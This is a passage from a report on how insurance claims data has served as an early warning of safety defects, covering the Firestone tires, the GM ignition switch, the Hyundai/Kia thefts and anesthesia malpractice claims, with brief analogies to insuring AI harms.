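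The carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, got only minor changes, and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes NHTSA's administrator as saying that the technology has progressed less than expected. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change.

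So the rule came 13 years after the first City Safety study, and its deadline is at least 18 years after that study. The early claims also can't justify every part of the rule. City Safety didn't work above 19 mph, so its record is little evidence of the benefits of braking at 62 mph.

### Who changed the cars?

The claims study came first, then the award, the promise and finally the rule, but that order doesn't prove that the insurers' institutes caused the spread of automatic brakes. Volvo had designed City Safety and made it standard before HLDI had any claims to analyze. Because Volvo sells its cars partly on their reputation for safety, its rivals had a commercial reason to catch up whether or not IIHS gave awards.

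The government was also involved early. NHTSA was developing its own braking tests by 2012. Carmakers covet its five-star ratings, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). By 2016 a carmaker might have promised automatic brakes to win an IIHS award, keep up with competitors or head off a stricter federal rule, and probably all three motives played a part.

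IIHS seems to have been able to move faster than NHTSA, because it could add a braking test to its award without writing a regulation or defending it in court. NHTSA announced in 2024 that its five-star program would cover several more features, including automatic braking for pedestrians. It then postponed the change to the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that the agency had not published the test procedures.

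Researchers could isolate the award's effect by comparing models that were competing for it with similar models that IIHS didn't test. If carmakers added brakes sooner to the first group, the award probably mattered. The order of events alone can't show this. Even if the award sped up adoption, the claims data would be only part of the reason. The claims studies had given IIHS a reason to think a track test was worth having, but IIHS gave its awards for performance on the track.

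### Hyundai and Kia thefts

City Safety was a safety feature the industry already hoped would work. The Hyundai and Kia thefts are closer to what an early-warning system is for, because a weakness in the cars caused claims to rise. Most carmakers had long since fitted immobilizers, which stop the engine from starting unless the right key is present. Immobilizers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models, according to HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025).

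Despite this, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias from model years 2011 to 2022 were close to the national average until 2020. They began to rise in mid-2020, and thefts of entire vehicles followed in 2021. Social media videos were teaching people how to steal the cars. KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia's new anti-theft software* reports a tenfold increase in thefts of certain models over three years.

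The national total would not have shown this. Across all manufacturers, theft claims for cars of the same ages averaged fewer than three per 1,000 vehicle-years in every month from 2019 to 2024. Among the Hyundais and Kias most at risk, the rate exceeded 37 in some months. HLDI saw the difference because it could use VINs to sort the claims by make and model.

Insurers may not have been the first to notice the thefts. The rise that began in mid-2020 is easy to see on a chart that runs to the end of 2024, but much harder to recognize after two or three bad months. HLDI's public warning, a bulletin published in 2021, came between about six and eighteen months after claims began to rise. Police heard about individual cases sooner, because people usually report a stolen car to the police before they claim for it. However, a city's police force sees mainly its own city and doesn't know how many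 insured Kias there are. Pooled claims were better suited to showing that the problem was spreading across states and was confined to particular cars.

HLDI couldn't tell from the claims how the thieves were getting in. Most insurers don't tell HLDI whether a theft claim is for a whole car, a stolen part or a bag taken from the back seat, so HLDI has to guess from the payment. If the insurer paid roughly what the car was worth, the thief probably took the car. Linking the thefts to missing immobilizers required knowing which models had them, which is information about the cars rather than the claims. In 2022 HLDI published a bulletin comparing theft losses for Hyundais and Kias with and without immobilizers.

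Only the carmakers could repair the weakness across so many cars. In February 2023, more than two and a half years after theft claims began to rise, Hyundai and Kia released a software update for many of them. Once a driver locks an updated car with the remote, it starts only with a key in the ignition. The companies gave HLDI the VINs of the eligible cars and the dates of the updates. HLDI could not have evaluated the fix without this data, because a VIN doesn't show software installed after a car leaves the factory.

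By the end of 2023, updated cars had 53% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. With another year of data, HLDI revised the figure to 46%, and to 52% for thefts of whole vehicles. It suspects that the gap narrowed because thieves were losing interest in Hyundais and Kias generally. If the update helped deter them, it also protected cars that never received it, and the comparison understates its benefit. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, because owners who got the update may have been more careful about where they parked, and the regression can't adjust for that.

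Updated cars also had 50% more vandalism claims. HLDI thinks this is most likely because thieves broke in, failed to start the car and left it damaged. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* lists broken windows, scratched doors and damaged steering columns as the usual results. An analyst who looked only at theft claims would have missed this increase.

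Theft claims for the cars eligible for the update peaked in mid-2023 and had fallen by about 70% by December 2024. The rate was still 10 or 11 per 1,000 vehicle-years at that point, and only about 40% of the eligible cars had received the update. Hyundai and Kia had to persuade millions of owners to have it installed, whereas a software developer that runs its product on its own servers can replace a faulty version for every customer at once.

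### Causes and rare defects

Both cases involved large changes in claim frequency, but a rare defect is much harder to find. In the 2015 study, the XC60 had 3,599 property damage claims in 129,127 vehicle-years. A brake fault that caused one extra crash for every 10,000 vehicle-years would have added about 13 claims, while chance alone can easily move a count of that size by 120 in either direction. The fault would have to be about nine times as common to stand out. A defect can kill many people without becoming that common, as happened with the Firestone tire failures.

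Even a clear rise in claims would not identify the cause. HLDI's records list the coverage each claim was paid under and the amount, but not whether the brakes failed, the sensor missed the car ahead or the driver was looking at a phone. HLDI could not tell whether drivers had switched City Safety off before they crashed. Someone has to examine the car, or at least read the adjuster's file, to find a defect in the vehicle.

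Some failures would also be recorded against the wrong car model. Suppose a car's automatic braking system stops it for no reason and the driver behind runs into it. The driver behind will usually be blamed, and that driver's liability insurer will pay for the damage. The property damage claim then counts against the following car's model and doesn't appear in the liability record of the car with the faulty system.

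## The Firestone tire failures and the reporting law that followed

On August 9, 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, sold mainly for the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. The tread and outer steel belt could peel off the rest of the tire at speed. Drivers sometimes lost control, and the Explorer, with its high center of gravity, could roll over. By January 2001, NHTSA had reports of 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, *Firestone Tire Recall*, 2001). State Farm, the largest American car insurer, had told the agency about the failures two years before the recall.

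### How State Farm noticed

Samuel Boyden worked in claims research at the Illinois headquarters of State Farm, which insured about one American car in five. An insurer that pays for a crash caused by a faulty product can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, a process called subrogation. State Farm therefore trained its claims staff to watch for unusual failures and to phone headquarters to ask whether a recall was under way. Boyden's office answered these calls and kept a record of them.

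At a hearing in September 2000, Boyden described what happened next (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). In June 1998 a claims handler called him about a Firestone ATX tire that had lost its tread, and three more calls followed in July. Boyden searched older records and found 17 similar cases. On July 22 he spoke to NHTSA and sent an e-mail about the 21 reports, 14 of which involved Explorers from model years 1991 to 1995. One crash had killed two people. Boyden had seen no such pattern with any other tire.

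Claims handlers called headquarters only if they thought it worthwhile, so Boyden didn't know how many tire failures State Farm had paid for and couldn't calculate a claim frequency. But the records named the brand of tire and noted that the tread had come off, details State Farm had a financial reason to record. The insurers' shared vehicle database would have included many of the same crashes without mentioning a tire.

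### From the first e-mail to the recall

Most of the dates below come from the House hearing. The 1996 entry comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the last from Rothberg and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | State agencies in Arizona complain about tread separations. Firestone engineers inspect the tires and blame abuse or low pressure. |
| July 22, 1998 | Boyden e-mails NHTSA about 21 reports. |
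| Summer 1999 | Boyden phones NHTSA and mentions 10 more, all from 1998. |
| September 1999 | Ford replaces Firestone tires on Explorers in countries around the Persian Gulf. It has no duty to tell NHTSA. |
| December 2, 1999 | Boyden tells NHTSA about roughly 35 more reports. |
| February 7, 2000 | KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcasts an investigation of the tires. |
| April 25, 2000 | At NHTSA's request, Boyden sends information on 70 reports. |
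| May 2, 2000 | NHTSA opens an investigation. It has 90 complaints, which include 4 deaths. |
| August 9, 2000 | Firestone announces the recall. NHTSA has over 300 complaints and 46 reported deaths. |
| August 31, 2000 | NHTSA has 1,400 complaints and 88 reported deaths. |
| January 2001 | NHTSA has about 4,300 complaints and 148 reported deaths. |

Boyden's first three messages warning NHTSA of State Farm's claims add up to 66 reports, and the fourth gave 70. The difference is not a count of new failures, because the fourth message covered only the period since 1996, while the first 21 reports went back further. NHTSA's administrator, Sue Bailey, described those 21 as spread over almost eight years, and later in the hearing over six.

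Early press reports also differed on whom State Farm had warned. According to Insurance Journal, one State Farm spokesman told the *Los Angeles Times* in August 2000 that the company had been complaining to Firestone since 1997 and had gone to the government in 1999. Another spokesman said later that day that State Farm had only asked Firestone to reimburse individual claims, and that it had first alerted NHTSA in July 1998. Boyden's testimony supports the second account.

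### Why the e-mail had no effect

Bailey had been in her job for three weeks when she testified. She first said an employee had analyzed Boyden's e-mail in 1998 and written a memo about it. She then corrected herself, because NHTSA staff had written the memo in August 2000 to reconstruct what had happened. The employee she had named could not remember receiving the e-mail. Some members of Congress blamed cuts to NHTSA's budget, but Bailey said a lack of money had not caused this lapse.

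State Farm's privacy rules may have made the reports easier to lose. The company removed names and vehicle identification numbers before sending reports to NHTSA, and Boyden doubted that such reports ever entered the agency's public database. If he was right, an analyst searching that database for Firestone tires would have found only complaints from drivers.

By the end of 1999, NHTSA had received only 46 complaints in nine years about the tires, of which Firestone had made about 47 million. Tires of every brand fail, often because of punctures or low pressure. Bailey's analysts told her that even the 46 complaints and State Farm's reports together would not have led to an investigation.

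Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that was suing Ford and Firestone at the time, disagreed. He testified that NHTSA often opened investigations after as few as two complaints, and that 21 reports of tire failure was an "almost astronomical" number. Most people whose tire fails buy another one and never tell the government. At one time, Ditlow's group received about 15,000 complaints a year about vehicles and no more than 100 about tires.

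Ditlow had the better argument. If hardly anyone reports a failed tire, dividing 46 complaints by 47 million tires is almost no guide to how often the tires fail. Comparing Firestone's tires with other brands in the same records would have been more useful. Boyden did a rough version of this when he noticed that no other tire showed the pattern, and NHTSA could have asked him for more. Bailey agreed that the agency had the power to begin an initial assessment in July 1998.

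Several members of Congress believed that NHTSA had also ignored its register of fatal crashes, in which they counted 29 deaths in Explorers with Firestone tires by the end of 1998. NHTSA replied in writing that the register did not record the brand of tire, so nobody could have searched it for Firestone. Investigators could look for Explorer crashes in which police had listed tires as a factor, but they did this only after deciding to open the case.

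Publicity prompted the complaints that finally persuaded NHTSA. Complaints nearly doubled between the end of 1999 and May 2, mostly after the KHOU broadcast. They more than quadrupled in the three weeks after the recall, although Firestone was already replacing the tires. Many of these later complaints must have described old failures that people hadn't thought to report. Voluntary reports became plentiful once the public knew about the hazard, when they were least needed as a warning.

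### Firestone's own files

Firestone had far more evidence than either State Farm or NHTSA, because people who blamed its tires for damage or injuries were demanding compensation from it directly. It received 37 of these demands in 1995 and 150 in 1996. The committee chairman's opening statement attached some of the yearly totals to the wrong years, but these dates follow from the 1997 to 1999 figures, which a colleague later read out from a chart.

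| Year | Claims against Firestone |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 16 |
| 1995 | 37 |
| 1996 | 150 |
| 1997 | 294 |
| 1998 | 384 |
| 1999 | 772 |

The number of tires on the road was also growing, but it is very unlikely to have quadrupled in a year. Firestone could therefore have seen a problem by the end of 1996, about a year and a half before Boyden's first e-mail and more than three and a half years before the recall. Boyden's warning came 18 months before the television report, 21 months before NHTSA opened its investigation and just over two years before the recall. The complaints NHTSA itself received gave it almost no lead time, because it did not consider them a pattern until the spring of 2000.

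Two senior Firestone executives testified that they had not seen the yearly claim totals. The company judged its tires mainly by "adjustments," which are replacements or discounts that dealers give to dissatisfied customers. The recalled tires were about average for Firestone by that measure. The company had never used injury and damage claims to assess its tires because it thought there were too few claims. The tires under scrutiny made up about 10% of its production from 1997 to 1999 but more than half of its tire claims.

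The two kinds of record probably captured different failures. A driver who notices a bulge or uneven wear takes the tire back to the dealer, while one whose tread comes off on the highway may wreck the car and seek compensation for much more than a new tire. Adjustments were more numerous, but they could look normal while serious crashes were increasing.

Ford did not have this information, because carmakers didn't provide the warranty on tires. It asked Firestone for the claims data on June 8, 2000, but didn't receive it until July 28 because the two companies first had to agree on how to keep it confidential. Ford then sorted the claims by tire, vehicle and factory. One factory, in Decatur, Illinois, had made less than a fifth of the tires in question but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999. The recall came 12 days after Ford received the data. The analysis was quick once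 someone had the files and wanted to examine them, as with the Hurricane Charley records.

Secrecy had also slowed others. Ditlow said that Ford and Firestone had settled lawsuits on condition that the victims kept quiet, and that his group heard of this only in late 1999. The committee's record lists settlements as early as September 1996.

Firestone's outside liability insurers might have learned little even if they had pooled their records. Some lawyers told reporters that Firestone had to pay the first $3.5 million of each claim itself, according to Rothberg and colleagues. The committee's list gives the amounts Firestone paid in 12 settlements, and only one, for $4.4 million in 2000, exceeds that figure. If the lawyers were right, the insurers would have paid nothing on the other 11. State Farm saw the failures early because it insured people who drove on the tires, under policies that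 covered ordinary crashes. If AI developers carry similarly large deductibles, their customers' insurers may see a fault long before the developers' own insurers do.

### State Farm's warnings about Toyota

State Farm also warned NHTSA about unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but these warnings gave little or no lead time. In February 2010, during Toyota's huge recalls, State Farm said that it had alerted the agency in late 2007. It then searched its records again and found that it had also contacted the agency in 2004.

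The Truth About Cars' *Toyota* (2010) reports that State Farm sent NHTSA data on 34 claims on March 2, 2004, and that NHTSA opened a formal investigation two days later, which it closed that July. Of the 34 claims, 29 involved Camrys from model years 2002 and 2003. State Farm may have strengthened the case for an investigation, but it was not the first to raise the problem. A Transportation Department spokeswoman said that NHTSA had known of the problem as early as December 2003, and The Washington Times (2010) also reports that the agency received complaints in 2003.

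The 2007 warning was a letter dated September 7 about a Camry crash, according to FindLaw. A recall of Toyota floor mats followed later that month. NHTSA said its own investigation of the crash had led to the recall, which is plausible, since an investigation begun after the letter could hardly have finished within weeks.

State Farm's policy helps explain why it didn't alert NHTSA earlier. A spokesman told Insurance Journal (2010) that the company went to the agency only after "significant activity, a noticeable trend." An insurer that waits for a trend will be more convincing than a driver who complains after one frightening incident, but it will often be later. With the Firestone tires, State Farm still came first because so few drivers complained.

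The claims also could not show what was wrong with the Toyotas. NHTSA (2010) gave the Senate two charts of State Farm's acceleration claims by model year, marked to show when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. No model year on the Camry chart had more than 30 claims. The charts show counts rather than claim frequencies, and even a clear rise after the change would not have ruled out floor mats or drivers pressing the wrong pedal as the cause.

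### What the TREAD Act requires

Before 2000, a manufacturer that identified a safety defect had five days to report it to NHTSA, but it did not have to report claims or lawsuits. Congress changed this within months of the recall by passing the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which authorized NHTSA to require regular "early warning" data from makers of vehicles and equipment. The law also raised penalties, ordered new tire standards to replace rules that dated largely from 1968, and required the Transportation Department to review how NHTSA decides whether to open an investigation.

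According to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015), manufacturers file the reports every quarter. They send only a count for some kinds of records and describe each case for others.

| Type of record | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| Consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers | A count, if the problem involves a part or condition on NHTSA's list |
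| Technical reports from sources other than dealers | Each report, if the problem involves a part or condition on the list |
| Claims and notices of death or injury | Each case, whether or not the list covers the problem |

Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about their repair bulletins and about foreign recalls of vehicles similar to those they sell in the United States. Before the rule on foreign recalls, Ford was able to replace tires abroad without telling the agency.

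A count can show that complaints about a car's steering have doubled, but NHTSA has to ask the manufacturer for the documents behind the count to find out what went wrong.

Congress had good reason to place the TREAD Act's reporting duty on manufacturers, since Firestone's files held the earliest and largest body of evidence. But a manufacturer has to pay for any recall, so it has a reason to describe failures vaguely or leave them out. An insurer that hopes to recover what it paid on a claim has a reason to show that the product was at fault. Because the duty doesn't extend to insurers, warnings like Boyden's still depend on an insurer choosing to give them.

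The system would probably have exposed the Firestone failures, because NHTSA would have received the rising claim numbers every three months, along with a separate entry for each death or injury. Some evidence suggests that it worked for later tires. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows*, Bridgestone/Firestone recalled tires twice in one year, allegedly because its early warning figures looked bad. The second recall covered 250,000 tires, and the company thought about 27,000 of them were still in use. Tires are a fairly easy case, though, and much easier than cars, because an analyst who knows a tire's brand, size and factory already knows most of what is needed to define a recall.

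### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, and the recalls eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the switch from "run" to "accessory," which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had accepted claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

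The Inspector General found that from 2003 to 2013 GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. Drivers sent another 9,266 complaints. Most of these probably had nothing to do with the switch, but some described the fault exactly. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM saying that the car had shut off three times while moving. A service manager had reproduced the problem by hitting the keychain with his knee.

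The reports were hard to connect because manufacturers had to sort every problem into one of 24 categories, while an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. NHTSA staff gave the example of a faulty air bag part inside a seat, which a manufacturer could file under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA's practice was to let them decide. The ignition switch reports ended up in several places:

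| Report | What it described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's complaint, September 2003 | A Saturn Ion shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and a headlight switch code |
| GM employee, March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway after a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM repair bulletin, February 2007 | The key could turn by accident and cut electrical power | Steering |
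| GM employee, May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| Fatal Cobalt crash, with a police report of February 2007 | The switch had probably turned off and kept the air bags from opening | None of the listed systems |

GM did not make all of these choices, since NHTSA's contractors assigned the headlight code to the first complaint. The bulletin had some connection to steering, because the fault was more likely to occur while the car was turning. Reasonable people could have picked most of these categories in good faith, but an analyst who counted reports under any one of them would have seen only part of the problem.

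The police report is the most striking of the five because the state trooper who wrote it had worked out what went wrong. While investigating the crash in Wisconsin, the trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key. The trooper concluded that the same thing had probably happened in this crash. NHTSA received the report in June 2007, and two employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One noticed that the car's data recorder showed the switch in the "accessory" position but attributed the air bag failure to the delay between the first and last impacts.

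NHTSA considered investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion that November, but decided not to and kept no record of why. An official then asked for more information, but the employee responsible for monitoring the issue left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for fatal incidents. GM reported the defect almost seven years after the trooper had written it down.

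So the data recorded the harm, and some of it identified the cause. The trooper succeeded by starting from one crash, reading what drivers had written and looking for matching accounts elsewhere. A 2008 review for NHTSA found that technical reports with a written description were the most useful part of the early warning data, because they could give investigators a specific fault to pursue. But NHTSA's investigative chiefs told the auditors that the counts were of little use.

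### Missing reports and false alarms

NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead of "fire" in technical reports so that they would not have to file the incidents as fires.

Others left out reports altogether. One carmaker admitted in October 2014 that it had omitted about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees had called the company about inconsistencies in its figures in late 2011 or early 2012 but never received a full explanation. The agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions. A large maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required reports for about ten years. NHTSA discovered this in 2004 and did nothing until 2014. The agency had never used its legal power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the director of its defects office said that it relied on the "honor system."

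NHTSA also checked manufacturers' counts less often over time. It asked for the documents behind them an average of 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but only four times a year from 2010 to 2014. Staff blamed the drop on a heavier workload.

A more basic problem was that NHTSA ran four statistical tests on the counts to find unusual models and trends without working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. Suppose an agency follows 300 models in 24 categories, which gives 7,200 counts each quarter. If it flags any count so high that chance would produce it only once in a thousand times, it should expect about seven false alarms a quarter even when every car is sound. Getting twenty flags instead of seven would be worrying. Without this baseline, NHTSA couldn't tell whether its list of suspicious models contained anything more than false alarms.

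NHTSA also rarely checked whether the tests worked. One standard method is to look for warning signs in part of the data and see whether they appear in the rest, but NHTSA had done this for only one of the four tests, when it introduced that test. The developer of another test said it should always produce the same result from the same data. Staff told the auditors that it produced different results on different runs, and managers had not treated this as a problem.

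Because of these weaknesses, complaints from drivers remained NHTSA's main way of finding defects. The agency received nearly 78,000 in 2014, about 330 per working day, and one employee read them all first, usually for a few seconds each. He passed about 10% to eight colleagues for closer review. He estimated that drivers named the wrong part in 50% to 75% of complaints. But complaints arrived daily, while manufacturers reported quarterly, and several of the eight reviewers said they relied less on the early warning data because it was out of date.

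### Earlier attempts at repair

The system had drawn criticism before the audit. According to a statement in the files of the Senate Commerce Committee, setting up its database cost $9.4 million through 2004, and running it through 2009 would cost an estimated $11.5 million more. The statement quotes an earlier finding by the Inspector General that the database could not automatically alert analysts when complaints and warranty claims about the same problem were both rising. Such comparisons would have been one of the main advantages of storing the sources together.

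In October 2011, after the Toyota recalls, the Inspector General made ten recommendations for improving how NHTSA found and handled defects. NHTSA agreed with all of them at least in part and had acted on nine by May 2013. When GM announced its recall nine months later, the agency still had not connected the ignition switch to the air bag failures. NHTSA delivered the tenth item, an assessment of how many staff the defects office needed and what skills they should have, in April 2015. When the Inspector General published a new report two months later, the three employees assigned to screen air bag complaints had received no training in air bags.

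## Malpractice claims and deaths under anesthesia

In the mid-1980s, American anesthesiologists began to study their profession's failures by going to insurers' offices and reading complete malpractice files, one at a time. This was much slower than the sorting of drivers' complaints at NHTSA, where the employee responsible gave most of them a few seconds each.

In the early 1980s anesthesiologists made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money that insurers paid for injuries to patients, and their premiums were high. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, recounts that Ellison Pierce, the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), responded in 1984 with several safety programs, since fewer injuries should lead to fewer claims and, eventually, lower premiums. One of the programs was the Closed Claims Project,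 which Cheney directed.

### How doctors read the files

According to *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986), the idea came from a lawyer, who suggested to a friend, a trainee anesthesiologist at the University of Washington, that insurers' files would contain a lot about what went wrong in anesthesia. The trainee and Ward read ten years of one insurer's files from Washington State, and the results helped persuade the ASA to attempt a national survey.

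Hospitals could not have learned as much from their own records, because anesthesia seriously injures so few patients. Keenan, Boyan and Eichhorn (1986), in *From the Literature*, report 27 cardiac arrests due solely to anesthesia among 163,240 anesthetics given over fifteen years at the Medical College of Virginia. Only seven of those patients had been healthy or mildly ill beforehand, which is about one every two years at a large hospital.

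A closed malpractice file usually held the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, experts' opinions, summaries of sworn testimony, the patient's outcome and the amount paid. HLDI's motor records contain almost none of this. Most AI claims wouldn't either, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask for forensic reports before settling major ones. Malpractice insurers collected so much detail because a lot of money was at stake. They collected little about dental injuries, which is partly why the project left those out.

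Volunteer practicing anesthesiologists read the files and filled in a standard form with detailed instructions. They judged whether the care had been adequate, whether the anesthetic could have caused the injury, and whether better monitors would have prevented it, even if nobody had such monitors at the time. The project's staff checked every form. If an investigator doubted a reviewer's judgment, a second investigator looked at the claim, and if they still disagreed, three investigators discussed it and decided.

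The project needed these judgments because a payment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. In a study of 1,004 of the lawsuits, patients had a better than 40% chance of receiving money even when the reviewers thought the care was appropriate (summarized in APSF Newsletter, *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications*, 1990).

Reviewers did not record locations or the names of patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers, so nobody could match an entry in the database to its original file. This protected everyone involved, but researchers could not go back to a file with a new question or notice that several injuries had happened at one hospital. If a database of AI claims left out the name of the model, researchers would similarly be unable to notice that several harms involved the same one.

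By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations. The participating companies insured about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists practicing in the United States. Some insurers now code their own files in a similar way. According to *Analysis of Closed Claims in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a large physician-owned malpractice insurer coded every closed claim in the study with a common clinical system.

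### Fourteen healthy patients

In spinal anesthesia, a doctor injects a drug near the spinal cord to numb the lower body, and the patient can stay awake. In 14 of the first 900 claims, an otherwise healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during an operation under spinal anesthesia. Doctors restarted all 14 hearts, but six of the patients died in the hospital, and only one of the eight survivors recovered enough to manage daily life without help.

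The files on these cases mostly showed adequate care. Experienced doctors had chosen the spinal anesthetic and were watching their patients. On average, only 1.6 minutes passed between the last check that breathing and circulation were normal and the first sign of trouble, and resuscitation began another 1.6 minutes later. Yet in *From the Literature*, Caplan, Ward and colleagues (1988) describe an "almost irresistible tendency" to assume negligence after such a disaster. Anyone who saw only one of these cases would probably have blamed carelessness or bad luck.

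Caplan and colleagues found two patterns when they compared the cases. In the first, seven patients had received enough sedation to look asleep and stop talking, and six of them turned blue before their hearts stopped. They may have been short of oxygen without anyone noticing.

In the other pattern, doctors gave some drugs early in the resuscitation but did not give epinephrine until about five minutes in. A spinal anesthetic blocks nerves that keep blood vessels tight, so the vessels relax and less blood returns to the heart. Chest compressions may then push too little blood to the brain. Epinephrine tightens the vessels again. Caplan and colleagues recommended an oxygen monitor for sedated patients, epinephrine early in the treatment of a sudden slow heartbeat, and a full dose as soon as the heart stopped.

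Fourteen bad outcomes were not enough to prove that the delay caused them. A patient who got epinephrine immediately and recovered would have had little reason to sue, so the files contained few such patients for comparison. Doctors everywhere may have given the drug late, and most of their patients may have survived. Cheney accepts that researchers can use closed claims to come up with explanations but not to test them, and notes that later case reports supported early drug treatment.

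Cardiac arrests continued after the warning. Pollard (2001), in *Cardiac Arrests During Spinal Anesthesia*, puts the rate at about one in every 1,000 spinal anesthetics. By then the database had 170 cases from spinal and epidural anesthesia, and almost 90% of them involved death or brain damage. Some of those patients were injured before the warning, so the total doesn't show that doctors ignored it.

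The project later found a danger that seems to have grown as practice changed. Among nerve injuries from the 1990s, spinal cord damage was the most common, which surprised the researchers. They linked it to spinal and epidural injections in patients taking blood thinners, and to injections for chronic pain.

### Oxygen and carbon dioxide monitors

Breathing problems accounted for 522 of 1,541 malpractice claims, according to *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), and 85% of those 522 involved death or brain damage. The largest group, 196 claims, came from inadequate ventilation, meaning the patient did not get enough air. In another 94, the doctor had put the breathing tube into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe.

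Doctors usually checked the tube's position by listening to the chest. Among the first 432 claims, Ward had already found 29 patients who died or suffered brain damage because nobody recognized that the tube was in the esophagus. In 18 of these cases, someone had listened to both sides of the chest. The 1990 study found that listening had misled the doctor in 48% of the esophageal cases with a record of the check. This shows that the standard check could fail badly, but 48% isn't its error rate, because a doctor who heard that the tube was in the wrong place could move it, and there would be no injury and no claim.

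Two newer devices could help. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. The stomach produces no steady supply of carbon dioxide, so a capnograph quickly reveals a misplaced tube. In an early subset of 156 claims, reviewers estimated that these monitors would have prevented 20% of the injuries, which accounted for $13 million of the $24 million insurers paid. A larger study, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), covered 1,175 claims from 17 insurers. Its reviewers judged that additional monitors could have prevented about a third of the injuries.

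The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have made prevention look easier than it was. Even if a monitor had warned that a patient lacked oxygen, the anesthesiologist would still have had to find the cause and correct it within minutes. The project tested whether reviewers agreed with one another by giving 48 case summaries to 42 anesthesiologists, and found their judgments fairly consistent. But they could have agreed because knowing the outcome swayed them all in the same way.

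### Whether the claims came before the standards

The claims findings came partly before and partly after the rules on monitoring.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Harvard's hospitals adopt monitoring standards after reviewing past claims and incidents. |
| March 1986 | Ward publishes early findings from 432 claims. |
| October 1986 | The ASA adopts national standards, which encourage both monitors but require neither. |
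| 1989 | The project publishes its larger study of monitors. The ASA votes to require pulse oximetry or an equivalent from January 1990. |
| May 1990 | The project publishes its study of breathing problems. |
| October 1990 | The ASA votes to require a carbon dioxide check after a doctor inserts a breathing tube, from January 1991. |

Eichhorn (1987) reports in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* that the committee that wrote the 1986 standards had read files from the project, from Washington State and from Harvard's malpractice insurer. So the early findings informed the first national rules, but they were not the only evidence, and Harvard had acted first. There, too, the process began with an insurer, whose questions led Harvard's anesthesiologists to examine past accidents, according to Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) in *From the Literature*. The Harvard standards then served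 as a template for the ASA's.

The carbon dioxide rule has the clearest connection to the project. Eichhorn (1991), in *ASA Standards Amended*, says that the project's findings on misplaced tubes inspired it. The project's organizers had observed that other safety efforts seemed to have done little to reduce these accidents. But a claim took about five years from injury to closure, so most of the misplaced-tube cases in the 1990 study probably predated the 1986 standards. The cases were therefore poor evidence that those standards had failed, though they were still good evidence against relying on a stethoscope, since its weaknesses had not changed.

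Voluntary incident reports supported the use of the same monitors, but later than claims data did. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* cites analyses, published in 1993, of 2,000 reports to the Australian Incident Monitoring Study. A monitor detected the problem first in 52% of the relevant incidents. Incident reports can include such successes, but a claims database consists almost entirely of cases in which problems were detected too late or not at all.

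In anesthesia, unlike the Firestone case, the people who found the problem could also act on it. The ASA set the rules for its own members, and a doctor who ignored them would almost certainly lose a lawsuit if a patient was injured as a result. Insurers also gave premium discounts of 15% to 25% in several states to anesthesiologists who followed the standards or used the monitors (Turpin, 1990, *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*).

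### How much safer anesthesia became

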